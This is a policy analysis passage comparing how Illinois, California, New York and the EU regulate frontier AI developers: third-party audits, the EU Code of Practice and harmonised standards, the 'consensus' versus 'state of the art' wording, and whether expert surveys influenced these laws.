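Three legislatures have endorsed almost the same rule, but not independently. Illinois lawmakers modelled their bill on the other two, and industry lobbyists urged them to create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislatures that copy one another, like judges who follow an opinion leader, add little evidence that the rule is good.

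### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's main addition is an annual third-party audit, starting in 2028, which no other state requires. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents endorsed third-party model audits, so the Illinois law may appear to adopt their recommendation.

The respondents, however, endorsed audits of models before deployment. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks once a year whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, and assesses its internal controls. A company that wrote a weak framework, followed it and released a dangerous model could receive a favourable report.

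The audit could still be useful. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. An auditor with this access should be able to find out whether a company that promised to test for biological risks did so.

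A company may redact the auditor's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to state officials. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Officials may therefore be unable to check whether the auditor's judgement was sound.

The Act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial audits, but it is much less clear that they exist for AI safety. In committee, a representative of the trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. This objection would be stronger if the auditors had to decide whether a model was safe. Deciding whether a company kept a promise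 is easier, at least when the promise is specific. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate with little guidance from the law.

### How European standards acquire legal force

The EU has a more formal way to give professional agreement legal effect. After European standards bodies write a harmonised standard, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that follow the standard are presumed to comply (the "presumption of conformity") only after the Commission publishes this reference.

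A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements. This can save it a lot of work, because a company that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it meets them. But even a standard that a committee agrees on unanimously doesn't give companies this presumption unless the Commission publishes its reference.

The AI Act also lets developers of general-purpose models use codes of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission released the first code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

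The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods. It lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

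Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

### "State of the art" and "consensus"

The American laws refer to "industry-consensus best practices", while the Code mostly asks for the "state of the art". Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and must keep it at or above that level. They review it at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. They also recognise that appropriate safety measures will often have to match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

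In ordinary usage, "consensus" and "state of the art" set very different standards. Suppose that ten companies make frontier models, and that a practice counts as consensus once eight of them follow it. Three reluctant companies could keep any new safeguard from qualifying. If the rule requires the state of the art, a single company that develops a better safeguard can raise the legal standard for the other nine, much as the few tugboats with radios helped to show that the others should have carried them.

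A drawback of a state-of-the-art rule is that the newest method may be expensive and only slightly better than the old one. The Code partly addresses this by calling for measures in proportion to the risk and recognizing companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

Neither phrase specifies how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires each signatory to describe and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The company therefore makes the first judgement, as it does in California, but in the EU the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can assess whether the company is complying with the Act.

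### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts, rather than companies or officials, wrote the Code. Nine of them are named on the title page of its safety and security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired one of the working groups.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, other businesses, civil society organisations, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to help draw up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In November 2024 they attended working group meetings, where they could comment, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in interactive polls. The chairs also received 354 written submissions on the first draft.

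This process had some advantages over the expert surveys, since participants could object to particular wording and see whether the next draft had changed. The polls most resembled a survey, but they only informed the drafters, who were free to disagree with the majority.

The number of participants doesn't show how much influence each group had. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they drew on research, international approaches, "industry best practice" and the expertise of providers and working group members. Providers also had their own workshops. A small charity would presumably have found it harder than a large company to follow successive drafts for ten months.

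IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups complained the Code was too restrictive, while civil society groups complained that its drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Either side could have been right, so complaints from both do not show that the drafters struck the right balance.

### Did the surveys influence any of these texts?

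Neither California's nor New York's law cites an expert survey or includes a statement that its drafters followed one, which would be the best evidence of influence. California's legislature names a state-commissioned report on frontier AI policy and testimony from its own hearings. Both legislatures also observe that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers disclosed enough. Lawmakers thus took the central requirement from company practice rather than from a survey of experts. But statutes seldom list everything their drafters read, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence that nobody used a survey.

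There is better evidence of other influences:

- Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to an official analysis by the California Legislature.
- OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the Illinois bill, and lawmakers amended it after recommendations and requests from Anthropic, a state agency, a non-profit and Senate Republicans.
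- Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in drafting the European Code, says in Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that the final version reflects most of its recommendations. This is the organisation's own assessment, and others may have made the same recommendations.

Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, was a vice-chair of a working group for the European Code and is named on the title page of its safety chapter. He certainly knew the survey's results and may have used them in discussion. But he also knew a great deal of other research on AI governance, so his involvement cannot show that the survey changed the text. The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues asked about systemic risks under the AI Act and appeared in the year that drafting began. It could therefore have influenced the Code, but the timing does not show that it did.

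The Code gives surveys one explicit role. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any of their existing models, and they may consider forecasts and surveys produced with other providers when they do. Surveys are used here to predict what will happen rather than to decide what companies should do. Companies should be cautious even about using them for prediction, because forecasters badly underestimated recent AI progress.

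Without direct evidence, one might look for similarities between the surveys and the laws. For some practices, the table compares mean agreement in 2023 with what the three states require.

| Practice in the 2023 survey | Mean agreement (M) | Closest requirement in the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Publish summaries of the assessments made under the company's own framework |
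| Commission third-party model audits | 1.8 | Describe the use of third parties; Illinois adds an annual compliance audit |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 1.7 | Report critical incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Pause development if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | No general duty to pause |
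| Assess risks before using a model internally | 1.0 | Regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |

The laws cover many of the same subjects but do not follow the experts' order of preference. Respondents supported pausing much more strongly than assessing internal use, but of the two, only internal use led to a specific duty to report to the state. California's incident rule leaves out most near misses because it generally applies only after someone has suffered harm. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits for some AI systems, but lawmakers removed this requirement despite the experts' near-unanimous support for audits.

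Europe also went further than the experts on telling governments before a release, an idea that respondents in 2023 were fairly lukewarm about (M = 0.9). Signatories must confirm their framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it, so the office should normally have the framework about a week before release.

Where the surveys and the laws match, they may have a common source. By 2023, companies were already assessing risks before release, and many researchers had recommended outside scrutiny. Legislators could easily have chosen the same requirements without knowing about the surveys.

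### When companies help define their own obligations

A law that refers to industry consensus is partly circular. Companies' habits become best practice, and the law then requires the same companies to explain how they follow it. If they all abandoned an expensive test, the law would require less of them, as would a duty of care that follows custom.

The circularity is stronger when the industry is small, because a few companies could change what counts as normal. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those who led work on the European safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. Signatories have also established a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently. Regulators can learn from its meetings, but companies can also use them to argue for more lenient interpretations.

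ARI's main criticism of SB 53 is that nobody outside the company sets a minimum standard. The law would allow a developer to state in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Even a developer that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have to reduce it only if its own framework said so. ARI also objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

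Illinois's audits will check whether companies keep the commitments they wrote themselves. This partly answers the objection about checking, but it makes the lack of a minimum standard for those commitments more obvious.

Defenders of the American approach can reply that a fixed minimum might soon be wrong. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. (Scott Singer was a lead writer of the report that the California legislature cites.) Their discussion of training compute illustrates the problem. If more efficient training made the 10²⁶ limit obsolete, the legislature would have to amend the law, but a company that discovers a better evaluation can add it to its framework at once.

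Companies also know things that regulators do not. An official who has never tested a frontier model could easily require a test that every model passes, including dangerous ones. Publishing the frameworks at least lets outsiders compare them, and a company that omits a precaution its rivals take may have to explain why to customers and journalists. The law also makes it harder for companies to abandon their promises quietly, though they can still do so openly.

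These are good arguments for letting companies propose methods and for updating rules often. They are much weaker arguments for letting companies decide what level of safety is enough, since that means deciding how much risk other people should bear.

### Giving a public body the final decision

A regulator could use the industry's knowledge without letting the industry set the minimum standard. ARI proposes a federal law that would let agencies start a formal standard-setting process, draw on best practices that emerge from companies' commitments, and hold companies to the resulting standards. The agencies could also update the rules, which matters more at the federal level than in California because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that it should.

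New York's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require an office within the state's financial regulator to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consider industry best practices and national and international standards, and seek comments from academics, civil society and developers. The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, also introduced the amendments that removed the original reasonableness requirement from the RAISE Act. S10456 was still in committee in June 2026.

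The bill would remove most of the circularity, because the office could require a useful test even if every company dropped it. Expert opinion would be evidence, and a body authorised by the legislature would decide what risk was unreasonable. The office could survey experts, but the bill does not require it to.

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", which would have the government license and oversee independent organisations that large developers hire to audit them. Virginia has passed a law directing officials to study a similar arrangement. Licensing would help ensure that auditors were competent and independent, but they would still need requirements to check developers against. If they checked only whether a developer kept its own promises, the developer would still decide how demanding those promises were.

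Public standards take time to write. The New York office would have more than two years from the bill's introduction, until July 2028, to adopt its first rules, and would then review them every year. An evaluation that looked demanding when officials began drafting could be too easy for the newest models by the time it became mandatory.
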